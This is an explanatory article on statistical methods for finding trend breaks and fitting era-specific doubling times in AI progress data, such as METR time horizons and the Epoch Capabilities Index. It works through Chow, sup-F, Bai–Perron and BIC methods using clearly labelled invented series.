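# Detecting trend breaks and fitting era-specific trends in AI progress data

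## Trend breaks, eras and doubling times

A trend break is a change in how fast a series grows, so that a single fitted trend no longer describes the data both before and after it. The date of the change is a breakpoint, and the period between two breakpoints, with its own fitted trend, is an era. In the study of AI progress, the series are quantities such as the computation used to train a model or the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Many forecasts in the field extend a line fitted to past models. If growth changed pace partway through the record, a line fitted to the whole record projects a pace that no longer holds. If it did not, an analyst who starts the line at the supposed change discards good data and may extend a short run of lucky results years into the future.

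### Exponential growth on a log scale

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time for each doubling. If it starts at A and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

y = A × 2^(t/T)

and taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ A + t/T.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Each doubling adds one to the logarithm, whether the series goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

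Real data scatter around the trend line, so a doubling time calculated from only two points is unreliable. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The doubling time is 113 days when calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but 89 days when calculated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.

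Least squares uses all the points. With z for log₂ y, the analyst picks the intercept a and slope b that make the sum of squared residuals (SSR) as small as possible:

SSR = Σ (zᵢ − a − b tᵢ)²

The slope that does this is b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where the bars mark averages. Because the distances are logarithmic, a model at twice the trend and a model at half the trend count as equally far off. The formula gives the most weight to points far from the average date, so the oldest and newest models affect the slope most.

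The doubling time is 1/slope with base-2 logs, 0.693/slope with natural logs and 0.301/slope with base-10 logs. A doubling time of T months is equivalent to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/T). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or about 3.3x a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported 3.6 months, or about 10x a year. In two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 11 hours on the slower trend and about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, on the faster one.

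### Kinds of break

On the log scale, one equation covers the simple breaks. For a breakpoint at date τ,

log₂ y = a + b t before τ, and log₂ y = a + b t + c + d(t − τ) from τ onwards.

The term c is a level shift, a one-off jump or drop after which growth may continue at the old rate. The term d is a slope change, a lasting change in the growth rate. The two can occur separately or together. Growth can also speed up smoothly, with the doubling time shrinking a little every month and no breakpoint.

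The table shows an invented series that starts at one minute and, except in the last column, doubles every six months for the first year. In the slope-change column, the doubling time falls to three months at month 12. In the level-shift column, the series jumps fourfold at month 12 and then keeps doubling every six months. In the "both" column, it jumps twofold and then doubles every four months. In the smooth column, the doubling time starts at 12 months and falls to 2.4 months by month 24.

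| Month | No break | Slope change | Level shift | Both | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 23 | 13 |
| 24 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 36 | 64 | 1,024 | 256 | 512 | 4,096 |

All four altered series are at 64 minutes in month 24, but a year later the highest is sixteen times the lowest. Someone who knows only that the newest model is well above the old trend therefore knows little about where the series will go. To identify the kind of change, they need the data points between the change and the present, and in AI data there are often only a handful.

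### Dates known in advance and dates found by searching

Suppose an analyst suspects that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, changed the pace of progress when OpenAI released them in September 2024. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then two lines split at that date, and compares the sums of squared residuals (SSRs). Two lines always fit at least as closely as one, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than noise would usually produce. Because the date comes from outside the data, the analyst makes only one comparison, and standard statistical tables give the threshold that noise alone would cross 5% of the time.

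An analyst with no date in mind tries every plausible month as the break and keeps the one that most improves the fit. This search is more likely to produce a false alarm than a test of a single date chosen in advance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Neighbouring months split the data in almost the same way, so their results are far from independent and the true chance is lower than 64%, but still well above 5%. The threshold for accepting a break therefore has to be higher. The break date is also an estimate, and its margin of error may be many months.

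If someone chose a break date after looking at the chart, it counts as a searched date, even if a plausible cause occurred around the same time. AI companies release notable models so often that almost any month has a release that could seem to explain a break.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often do not publish the total, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) for each token (word fragment) of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and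 the share of peak speed achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when they run for 90 days at 40% of peak.

Compute is the most concrete of the series here because both methods estimate a physical count. But it is an input, so a faster rise in compute shows that developers are spending more on training and does not directly measure what the resulting models can do. Researchers have divided the history of compute into eras, with growth speeding up around 2010, at the start of deep learning.

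### Time horizon

A time horizon is the output of a statistical model. To produce one, METR first assembles a task suite, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks, from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of around 30 hours. TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, and METR has since added harder ones in TH2.

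METR then pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR had measured human times for only 5 of 31.

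Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula as

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's human time, h is the horizon and β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. For an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. METR estimates the margin of error by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, refitting the curve each time and measuring the spread of the results. The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 320 minutes and the interval runs from 170 to 729.

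A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, in one domain, for people with little prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each horizon without using release dates and plots it against the release date only afterwards, so the method does not assume the roughly exponential rise it finds. However, equal steps on the log scale need not be equal steps in difficulty. In their reanalysis, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

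A uniform proportional error in the human task times shifts the level of the horizon trend but not its slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, every base-2 logarithm rises by one, and the slope stays the same. The results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), roughly match this. A systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler says the public data cannot rule out, is that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

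### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because every model scores near zero at first and every good model soon scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one long series. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks and links them through models that have scores on more than one. Two models with no benchmark in common can therefore be compared if other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

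The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has the same S-shaped curve as METR's:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near its difficulty. For example, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has the same difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range.

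The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, new data can shift the scores of old models, so a trend fitted to last year's download may differ slightly from one fitted to today's.

ECI's scale is already linear in capability, so analysts fit a straight line to the raw scores, without taking logarithms, and report points per year. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI did this for the 13 reasoning models that were each the best at release, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, and got 14 points a year. A doubling time has no meaning for such a series unless the points are converted to another measure. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rough conversion of five points to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which would make 14 points a year a doubling every 4.3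 months. That conversion dates from the index's launch and may have changed since. There is decent evidence for some link between the two measures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons.

### Short windows and long ones

A forecaster using any of these series has to decide how far back to start the trend line. In the slope-change column of the table above, a single line fitted to the five points from month 0 to month 24 gives a doubling time of four months, but the series actually doubled every six months and then every three. Extended to month 36, the line predicts about 390 minutes, while the true figure is 1,024.

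Starting later avoids the averaging but makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the true doubling time is six months and models typically land about 40% above or below the trend. Eighteen models spread evenly over three years give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.3 to 6.9 months, while six models spread over one year give 3.3 to 35 months. Cutting the window to a third of its length makes the interval for the slope six times as wide, because the analyst has fewer points and they span less time.

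The doubling time estimated from METR's data can depend heavily on the starting date. In METR's January 2026 analysis, it was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. The pattern could come from a real speed-up, or in part from a few strong recent models.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, but the evidence was ambiguous, and Cotra settled on a median forecast of 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The previous leader, released only two and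 a half months before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about five hours. Over that gap, a seven-month doubling time predicts an increase to between six and seven hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time predicts an increase to between eight and nine. Both ranges fall within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that model alone could not distinguish the two trends.

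## Testing for a break at a proposed date

Several consecutive models provide more information than one, but an analyst still needs a rule for deciding when the trend bends too sharply for noise to be a good explanation. For a date proposed in advance, analysts usually use the Chow test. In *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, Chow (1960) asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. Hansen (1992) counted the split-sample version among the most common tests in applied econometrics.

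### One line against two

The test applies to a series of n points on the log scale and a break date that the analyst fixed beforehand. It has four steps.

1. Fit one line to all the points and record its sum of squared residuals, SSR_one.
2. Split the series at the proposed date, fit a separate line to each part, and add the two sums of squared residuals to get SSR_two.
3. Compute F = [(SSR_one − SSR_two)/k] / [SSR_two/(n − 2k)].
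4. Compare F with the critical value of the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

Here k is the number of parameters in each line, which is two (an intercept and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter. The denominator estimates the noise from the variation that the two lines leave unexplained. Without a break, the extra parameters only fit noise, and F is usually around 1.

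The following series is invented. It has ten points, six months apart, in base-2 logs of minutes:

0.2, 0.7, 2.1, 3.3, 3.8, 4.9, 7.2, 8.7, 11.3, 12.8

One line through all ten has a slope of 1.41 doublings per half-year, a doubling time of about 4.2 months, and its SSR is 5.76. Suppose the analyst had a reason from outside the series to propose a break between the sixth and seventh points. The separate lines have slopes of 0.97 and 1.94, or doubling times of about 6.2 and 3.1 months. Their SSRs are 0.27 and 0.24, which add up to 0.51. So

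F = [(5.76 − 0.51)/2] / [0.51/6] ≈ 31.

The 5% critical value of F with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom is 5.14. If the series had no break, noise would produce an F of 31 or more about 0.07% of the time.

The analyst can therefore reject a single straight line. But the test covers the intercept and slope together, so a large F could come from a level shift, a slope change or both. In this series, the two fitted lines cross just before the sixth point, and a slope change starting there accounts for nearly all the improvement in fit.

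A large F also does not show that anything happened on a particular date. A quadratic curve, which bends smoothly and has one more parameter than the straight line, reduces the SSR of the same ten points from 5.76 to 1.07. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if a series accelerates continuously, a break test with enough data will reject the unbroken line and locate a break, even though the series has none. Rejecting the single line is therefore evidence that growth was not constant, but the analyst still has to compare a broken line with a smooth curve separately.

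### What the test assumes

The threshold of 5.14 depends on some assumptions, including that the errors (the distances between the data points and the true trend) are independent of one another. If neighbouring models tend to fall on the same side of the trend, the test will too often indicate a break where there is none.

The errors must also have the same variance before and after the proposed date, because the test's denominator pools the residuals from both segments. When the recent segment is both shorter and noisier than the old one, the pooled estimate understates the recent segment's noise, and false alarms become more common. Time horizon data may have this problem, since METR's 95% interval spans a factor of about four for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. For such cases, Hansen's forecasting lecture notes, *Structural Breaks* (2012), recommend a Wald test, which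 compares the two sets of coefficients directly and can use a separate noise estimate for each segment. In a series as short as ten points, the errors should also be normally distributed, because there are too few of them for averaging to compensate for a non-normal distribution.

The remaining assumption is that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. In practice people break this one most often.

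### When the late segment is too short to fit

Two points always lie exactly on a line, and one point does not determine a line at all. When the proposed break is that recent, the analyst can use the predictive version of the Chow test. It fits a line to the early points only and measures how much worse the fit becomes when the line has to accommodate the late ones as well. With n₁ early points and m late ones,

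F = [(SSR_all − SSR_early)/m] / [SSR_early/(n₁ − k)],

and the critical value comes from the F distribution with m and n₁ − k degrees of freedom.

Suppose the invented series had stopped at the seventh point. A line through the first six points has an SSR of 0.266, and a line through all seven has an SSR of 1.171. F is then (1.171 − 0.266)/(0.266/4), or about 13.6, which exceeds the critical value of 7.71. With one late point, the test is the same as checking whether that point falls inside the early trend's prediction interval. The early trend predicts 60 minutes, with a 95% interval from 30 to 118, and the seventh point is outside it at 147.

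Dufour (1980), in *Dummy variables and predictive tests*, showed a convenient way to do the calculation by adding a dummy variable to the regression for each late point. Each dummy equals one for its point and zero everywhere else, and its coefficient is the gap between that point and the early trend. The regression therefore also provides a separate test for each late point.

The predictive test can show that the new points do not fit the old trend, but it cannot distinguish a faster slope from a one-off jump or a single odd model. As Chow argued, it is also the weaker choice once the late points outnumber the parameters of the line. Like the ordinary version, it needs a date fixed in advance, and an analyst who runs it because the latest model looks remarkable has used the data to choose the date.

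### Why a date picked by eye inflates false positives

Picking a break date from the chart amounts to searching the data for one, because the analyst picks the place where the points happen to bend, which is roughly where the Chow statistic is largest. The usual threshold is too low for the largest of many values, because it is meant for a statistic computed at a single date chosen in advance.

In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how often a test finds a false break when the date is chosen from the data. Economists had suspected a break in postwar US output growth and had proposed several dates. Christiano simulated 1,000 series of 158 quarters from each of two models of output with no trend break, picked the date with the largest F in each series, and applied the textbook threshold of 3.1. The test's nominal false-positive rate was 5%, but it found a break in 98%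 of the series from one model and in practically all of those from the other.

Part of the excess of false breaks arose because the textbook threshold was too low for these data, even when the date was fixed in advance. After Christiano corrected for that, choosing the date from the data still produced false breaks in 65% to 72% of the series. Restricting the search to the six years around the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced the rate to between 17% and 20%, still at least three times the nominal rate. In the real data, the largest F statistic was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. It looked significant at the 0.5% level if the date was treated as fixed in advance, but when the date was chosen by searching, series without a break produced a value that large more than 40% of the time.

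A similar case arose in climate science, where many researchers argued that global warming had slowed after about 2000. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, simulated 10,000 temperature series with a constant trend and realistic noise. For the British HadCRUT4 record, a 14-year period chosen at random had less than a 2% chance of showing a trend as low as that of 2001–2014, but 31% of the simulated series contained at least one such period. For NASA's record, the figures were under 10% and 73%. Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, collected 90 papers on the supposed pause and found start dates ranging from 1995 to 2004, usually chosen with little or no statistical justification.

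Hansen's 1992 article uses the 1974 oil shock to show that a plausible cause does not make a break date independent of the data. Economists "know" that the shock slowed growth because growth slowed afterwards. AI forecasters face the same problem. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant judged from the plot that the breakpoint could move as late as mid-2024 if that better fit people's beliefs about training methods. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but the same data points cannot then test it at the usual threshold.

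A test statistic is stronger evidence of a break when the proposed date comes from an independently documented cause than when the analyst found it by searching the data. ETCCDI's *RHTest (0.9)*, a guide to software for checking climate records, gives the example of a series of 38 January values with a possible step in 1933 and an F statistic of 6.613. If the station's records document a cause, such as a change of instrument, the step is significant with 98.55% confidence. If the analyst found the date by searching, the same F statistic is below even the 90% threshold.

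### The sup-F test

Since most analysts look at the data before choosing a break date, the practical remedy is to search openly and set a higher threshold for significance. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed computing the Chow statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest. Few people used this procedure for three decades because nobody knew what values noise alone would produce. Donald Andrews and others worked out the distribution around 1990, and the procedure became known as the sup-F test, where "sup" is short for "supremum", or least upper bound.

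For the invented series, with at least three points on each side, the search covers five dates.

| Split after point | Slope before | Slope after | SSR of two lines | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.69 | 2.35 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 0.53 | 29.6 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.51 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 1.11 | 2.05 | 1.37 | 9.6 |

The sup-F statistic is 31.0. The F statistics at four of the five dates exceed the critical value of 5.14, so an analyst who had proposed a break after the fourth point would also have obtained a significant result. A significant Chow test at a proposed date is therefore weak evidence that the break occurred at that date rather than another.

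The search leaves out the dates nearest the ends of the series, a step called trimming, because a very short segment gives an unreliable slope and can produce a large statistic by chance. Lund and Shi (2025) explain in *Single Changepoint Procedures* that without trimming, the largest statistic grows without limit as the series lengthens, even when there is no break. Hansen recommends in his lecture notes leaving out 15% of the observations at each end. Trimming gives the test low power to detect recent breaks, which matter most to a forecaster.

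Less trimming raises the threshold, because searching more dates creates more chances of a false alarm. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected tables, whose entries must be divided by the number of parameters to match the F formula used here. For two parameters and 15% trimming, the 5% value is 11.72, or 5.86 in F form. In a long series, the threshold for one date fixed in advance is only 3.00.

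These tables are for stationary explanatory variables, meaning variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In a trend line the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases and so is not stationary. Lund and Shi computed separate values for trend lines, and theirs are higher.

| Trimming at each end | 5% threshold, stationary variables (Andrews) | 5% threshold, trend lines (Lund and Shi) |
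|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 7.44 |
| 5% | 6.40 | 7.02 |
| 10% | 6.09 | 6.72 |
| 15% | 5.86 | – |

Both sets of values are for long series, and AI series are short. Leaving out three of ten points at each end amounts to 30% trimming, for which Andrews's tables give 5.17 in F form. The exact threshold for ten points and a single date fixed in advance is 5.14, so using the table value barely corrects for searching across dates. A cruder but safer method is to test each of the five dates at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, however strongly the five results are related. The 1% threshold with ten points is 10.9. The invented series passes this too, but a series with an F of 7 would fail, even though it would pass every threshold in the two Andrews and Lund–Shi columns at 10% trimming or more.

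A bootstrap, which simulates the threshold for the series at hand, is less wasteful. The version in Hansen's lecture notes, the fixed-regressor bootstrap, keeps the actual dates and replaces each observed value with a random draw from a normal distribution whose spread matches that point's residual. It then runs the entire search on the artificial series and records the largest statistic. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest statistic was at least as big as that of the real series. The method suits AI data because it retains the irregular release dates, whereas Lund and Shi's values assume evenly spaced points, but it requires uncorrelated errors.

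The correction can change whether a result is statistically significant. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US output growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic had a p-value of 0.008 according to the standard tables, but 0.106 according to the bootstrap.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use computing time when they design experiments, relative to human experts. To find a break in the trend, it computed a Chow F statistic at each release date with at least three models on either side, then chose the date with the largest F, in December 2025. The fitted doubling time fell from 14 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. Because the date came from a search, its F has to be compared with a threshold that accounts for the search. A scan for one break is also only a starting point when a series may have several, and the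 Bai–Perron method is designed for that case.

### Joined lines and separate lines

The Chow test fits two unconnected lines, so the series is free to jump at the breakpoint. Segmented regression forces the lines to meet there. In terms of the general equation for a break, it sets the level shift c to zero and estimates only the slope change d:

log₂ y = a + b t + d × max(0, t − τ).

Joined lines need three parameters where separate lines need four. For a date fixed in advance, the test statistic becomes

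F = (SSR_one − SSR_joined) / [SSR_joined/(n − 3)].

For the ten-point series with the joint at the sixth point, the slopes are 0.99 and 1.99, and the SSR is 0.53. F is about 69, above the critical value of 5.59. Both methods find a clear break, as expected when the two lines nearly meet even without being forced to.

They part company when the series jumps. Here is another invented series, again with ten half-yearly points in base-2 logs:

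0.1, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8, 4.0, 7.1, 7.9, 9.2, 9.8, 11.0

Each of the last five values is seven doublings above the corresponding value in the first five. Steady growth of one doubling per half-year accounts for five of those doublings, and a fourfold jump in the middle accounts for the other two. Separate lines recover this pattern. Both have a slope of 0.97, a doubling time of 6.2 months, and F is about 46. Joined lines that meet halfway between the fifth and sixth points show no change. Both have a slope of 1.30, a doubling time of 4.6 months, and F is zero. Joined lines cannot represent a jump, so the jump raises the slope across the whole series. A year after the last point, the joined lines' projection is about twice as high as that of the separate lines.

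Joined lines are better at detecting a slope change that is real but modest. With ten points and a break date fixed in advance, separate lines must reduce the single line's SSR by 63% to be significant. Joined lines need a reduction of only 44% because they have one fewer parameter.

Separate lines can also make a slowdown or a speed-up look more convincing than it is. In the temperature debate, a separate line for the years after 2001 can start at a higher level and so have a much flatter slope. Comparing only the slopes ignores that jump. When Rahmstorf and colleagues applied a Chow test, which tests for a change in level and slope together, the p-value was 0.0635 for HadCRUT4 and 0.295 for the record of the US agency NOAA, without adjusting for the choice of date. With joined lines, none of the five temperature records reached even 80% confidence that the trend had changed in 2001.

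When the change in trend is large, choosing joined or separate lines hardly affects the test result, though it can change the estimated date of the break. Lund and Shi searched NOAA's temperatures for 1850 to 2023 with both methods. Each method detected a roughly tenfold increase in the warming rate, with a p-value below 0.1%. The estimated break was in 1970 with joined lines and 1976 with separate lines.

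Rahmstorf and colleagues preferred joined lines partly because a sudden jump in the underlying global temperature is physically implausible. In AI, however, a new training method or a change in the task suite could raise scores at once and leave the later growth rate unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits independent lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows a change in level as well as slope, and also fits a joined, segmented line with at most one breakpoint.

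When the two kinds of fit disagree, an upward jump with little change in slope suggests a one-off gain. If the later line is steeper but starts well below the end of the earlier one, the steeper slope is suspect, because the best available capability rarely falls. More likely, a weak model just after the split or a strong one just before it has tilted the lines.

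## Searching for unknown and multiple break dates

A long series may have more than one break. Growth could speed up at one date and slow again at another, and a search for a single break can miss both if the last era resembles the first. Economists usually handle this with the Bai–Perron method. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) develops the statistical theory, and *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) describes an efficient way to do the calculation.

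### The Bai–Perron method

The method fits a separate line to each segment, as the Chow test does, but treats both the number of breaks and their dates as unknown. It has four steps.

1. Set a minimum segment length.
2. Fit a line to every admissible segment and record its SSR.
3. For each number of breaks, find the combination of segments with the lowest total SSR.
4. Choose the number of breaks.

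The minimum segment length excludes very short segments, as trimming does in the sup-F search. With a minimum of two points, five two-point segments would fit the invented ten-point series from the previous section perfectly. Kim, Qu and Perron (2026), in *sysbreak*, recommend a minimum of 10% to 20% of the observations. For ten points that is only one or two, so in a short series the analyst should set the minimum as a number of points. This example uses three, as before.

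Ten points contain 55 possible segments, counting single points, but only 14 of them have at least three points and leave either no points or at least three on each side. Their SSRs are as follows.

| First point | Last: 3 | Last: 4 | Last: 5 | Last: 6 | Last: 7 | Last: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.183 | 0.264 | 0.266 | 1.171 | 5.763 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.060 | 0.828 | 2.211 |
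| 5 | – | – | – | – | 0.240 | 0.564 |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.267 |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.242 |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.202 |

Every possible fit is a sum of entries in this table. For one break, the best sum is 0.266 + 0.242 = 0.508, with the break after the sixth point.

For more breaks, the method uses dynamic programming, which builds the best long partition from the best short ones. With two breaks, the last segment must start at point 7 or point 8. If it starts at point 7, the first six points can only be split after the third, for an SSR of 0.195. If it starts at point 8, the first seven points can be split after the third (0.963) or the fourth (0.423), and the worse split can be discarded because the same last segment follows both. Adding the SSR of the last segment gives totals of 0.437 and 0.625, respectively, so the best pair of breaks is after the third and sixth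 points.

This saves little work with ten points but a lot in a long series. A 120-month series with four breaks and each segment at least one year long can be divided in 635,376 ways, but these divisions use at most 7,260 different segments.

For breaks in a linear trend, the case that matters for AI forecasters, it is safer to search for all the breaks together than one at a time. The one-at-a-time method finds the single best break, fixes it, and then looks for another within each part. This eventually finds all the breaks in many kinds of regression, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a survey by Casini and Perron (2018), cites a proof that the result fails for linear trends.

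### Choosing the number of breaks by testing

Adding a break never raises the minimum SSR as long as the segments can still be divided, so analysts cannot use the SSR alone to determine the number of breaks. Bai and Perron proposed a sequence of tests called sup-F(l+1 | l), each comparing l breaks with l + 1. Analysts start from the best fit with l breaks, search every segment for one more, and pick the one that reduces the SSR most. If the reduction is significant, they accept the break and test for another. The threshold rises with l because there are more segments in which noise could produce a false break.

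In the invented series, the first comparison is the sup-F test of no break against one. Its statistic of 31.0 is well above even the cautious threshold of 10.9. The second comparison keeps the break after the sixth point and looks for another. Only the first six points are numerous enough to split again, and splitting them lowers the total SSR from 0.508 to 0.437. In the same form as the Chow statistic,

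F = [(0.508 − 0.437)/2] / [0.437/4] ≈ 0.3,

which is smaller than noise typically produces. The procedure stops at one break.

Sequential testing can also stop too early. Suppose a series doubles every six months, then every three months for a while, and then every six months again. No single break describes it well, so the first test may find nothing and end the search. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which computes the statistic for every number of breaks up to some limit, usually five, and uses the largest value. If that test finds any break, the sequence can start from one break rather than none. In simulations they cite, the double maximum test was almost as powerful as a test that assumed the right number of breaks, and sequential tests estimated the number better than information criteria did.

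### BIC and the price of a break date

An information criterion gives every candidate model a score and so avoids a chain of tests. It can also compare models that are not special cases of one another, such as a broken line and a smooth curve. The most common one for this purpose is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also called Schwarz's criterion. For a least-squares fit, leaving out terms common to all models, it is

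BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + p ln n,

where n is the number of points, p is the number of estimated parameters and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds ln n for each parameter.

Analysts disagree about how to count a break date when penalizing a model for its number of parameters. In *Estimating the number of change-points via Schwarz' criterion*, Yao (1988) counted each date as one more parameter. He proved that the estimated number of breaks then converges to the true number as the data grow, for independent, normally distributed data whose average jumps at unknown dates. In *On Segmented Multivariate Regression*, Liu, Wu and Zidek (1997) proved a similar result for regression lines, using a modified form of Schwarz's criterion.

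The usual argument for BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter does not apply to a break date. That argument approximates the likelihood near its peak with a smooth curve, but Siegmund explains in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion* that the likelihood is not differentiable in the break date. When separate lines are fitted before and after the break, moving the date by a week changes the fit only if the date passes a data point, and then the change is abrupt. Zhang and Siegmund (2007) found in *A Modified Bayes Information Criterion* that the classic BIC works poorly for this reason. They derived different penalties and applied them to genetic data.

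Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj (2010), in *Model Selection Criteria in Multivariate Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, arrived at a penalty of 2 ln n for each break date. They treat every date as about equally likely before seeing the data, so any particular date has a probability of roughly 1/n. BIC is built from −2 times the logarithm of a probability, and −2 ln(1/n) is 2 ln n. A rough argument about precision gives the same figure. As data accumulate, the error in an ordinary parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the error in a break's position, as a fraction of the series, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Estimating a break's position that precisely means choosing among many more alternatives, which justifies a larger penalty.

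Kurozumi and Tuvaandorj made a similar correction to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each ordinary parameter. In the simplest cases, their version adds 6 for each break date. The larger penalty offsets the improvement in fit that comes merely from searching for the best date.

For the ten-point series, the three ways of counting give these BIC scores.

| Model | SSR | Dates free | ln n per date | 2 ln n per date |
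|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 5.76 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 1.07 | −15.5 | −15.5 | −15.5 |
| One break, joined lines | 0.53 | −22.4 | −20.1 | −17.8 |
| One break, separate lines | 0.51 | −20.6 | −18.3 | −16.0 |
| Two breaks, separate lines | 0.44 | −17.5 | −12.9 | −8.3 |

One break scores better than none or two, however the break dates are penalized. Its advantage over a quadratic is less certain. Separate lines beat the quadratic by about five points when break dates carry no penalty, but by only half a point when each date adds a penalty of 2 ln n. Joined lines still lead by more than two points under that penalty, which is probably too harsh for them because their fit changes gradually as the joint moves. So growth in this series clearly did not stay constant, but the evidence that it changed at one date rather than gradually is much weaker.

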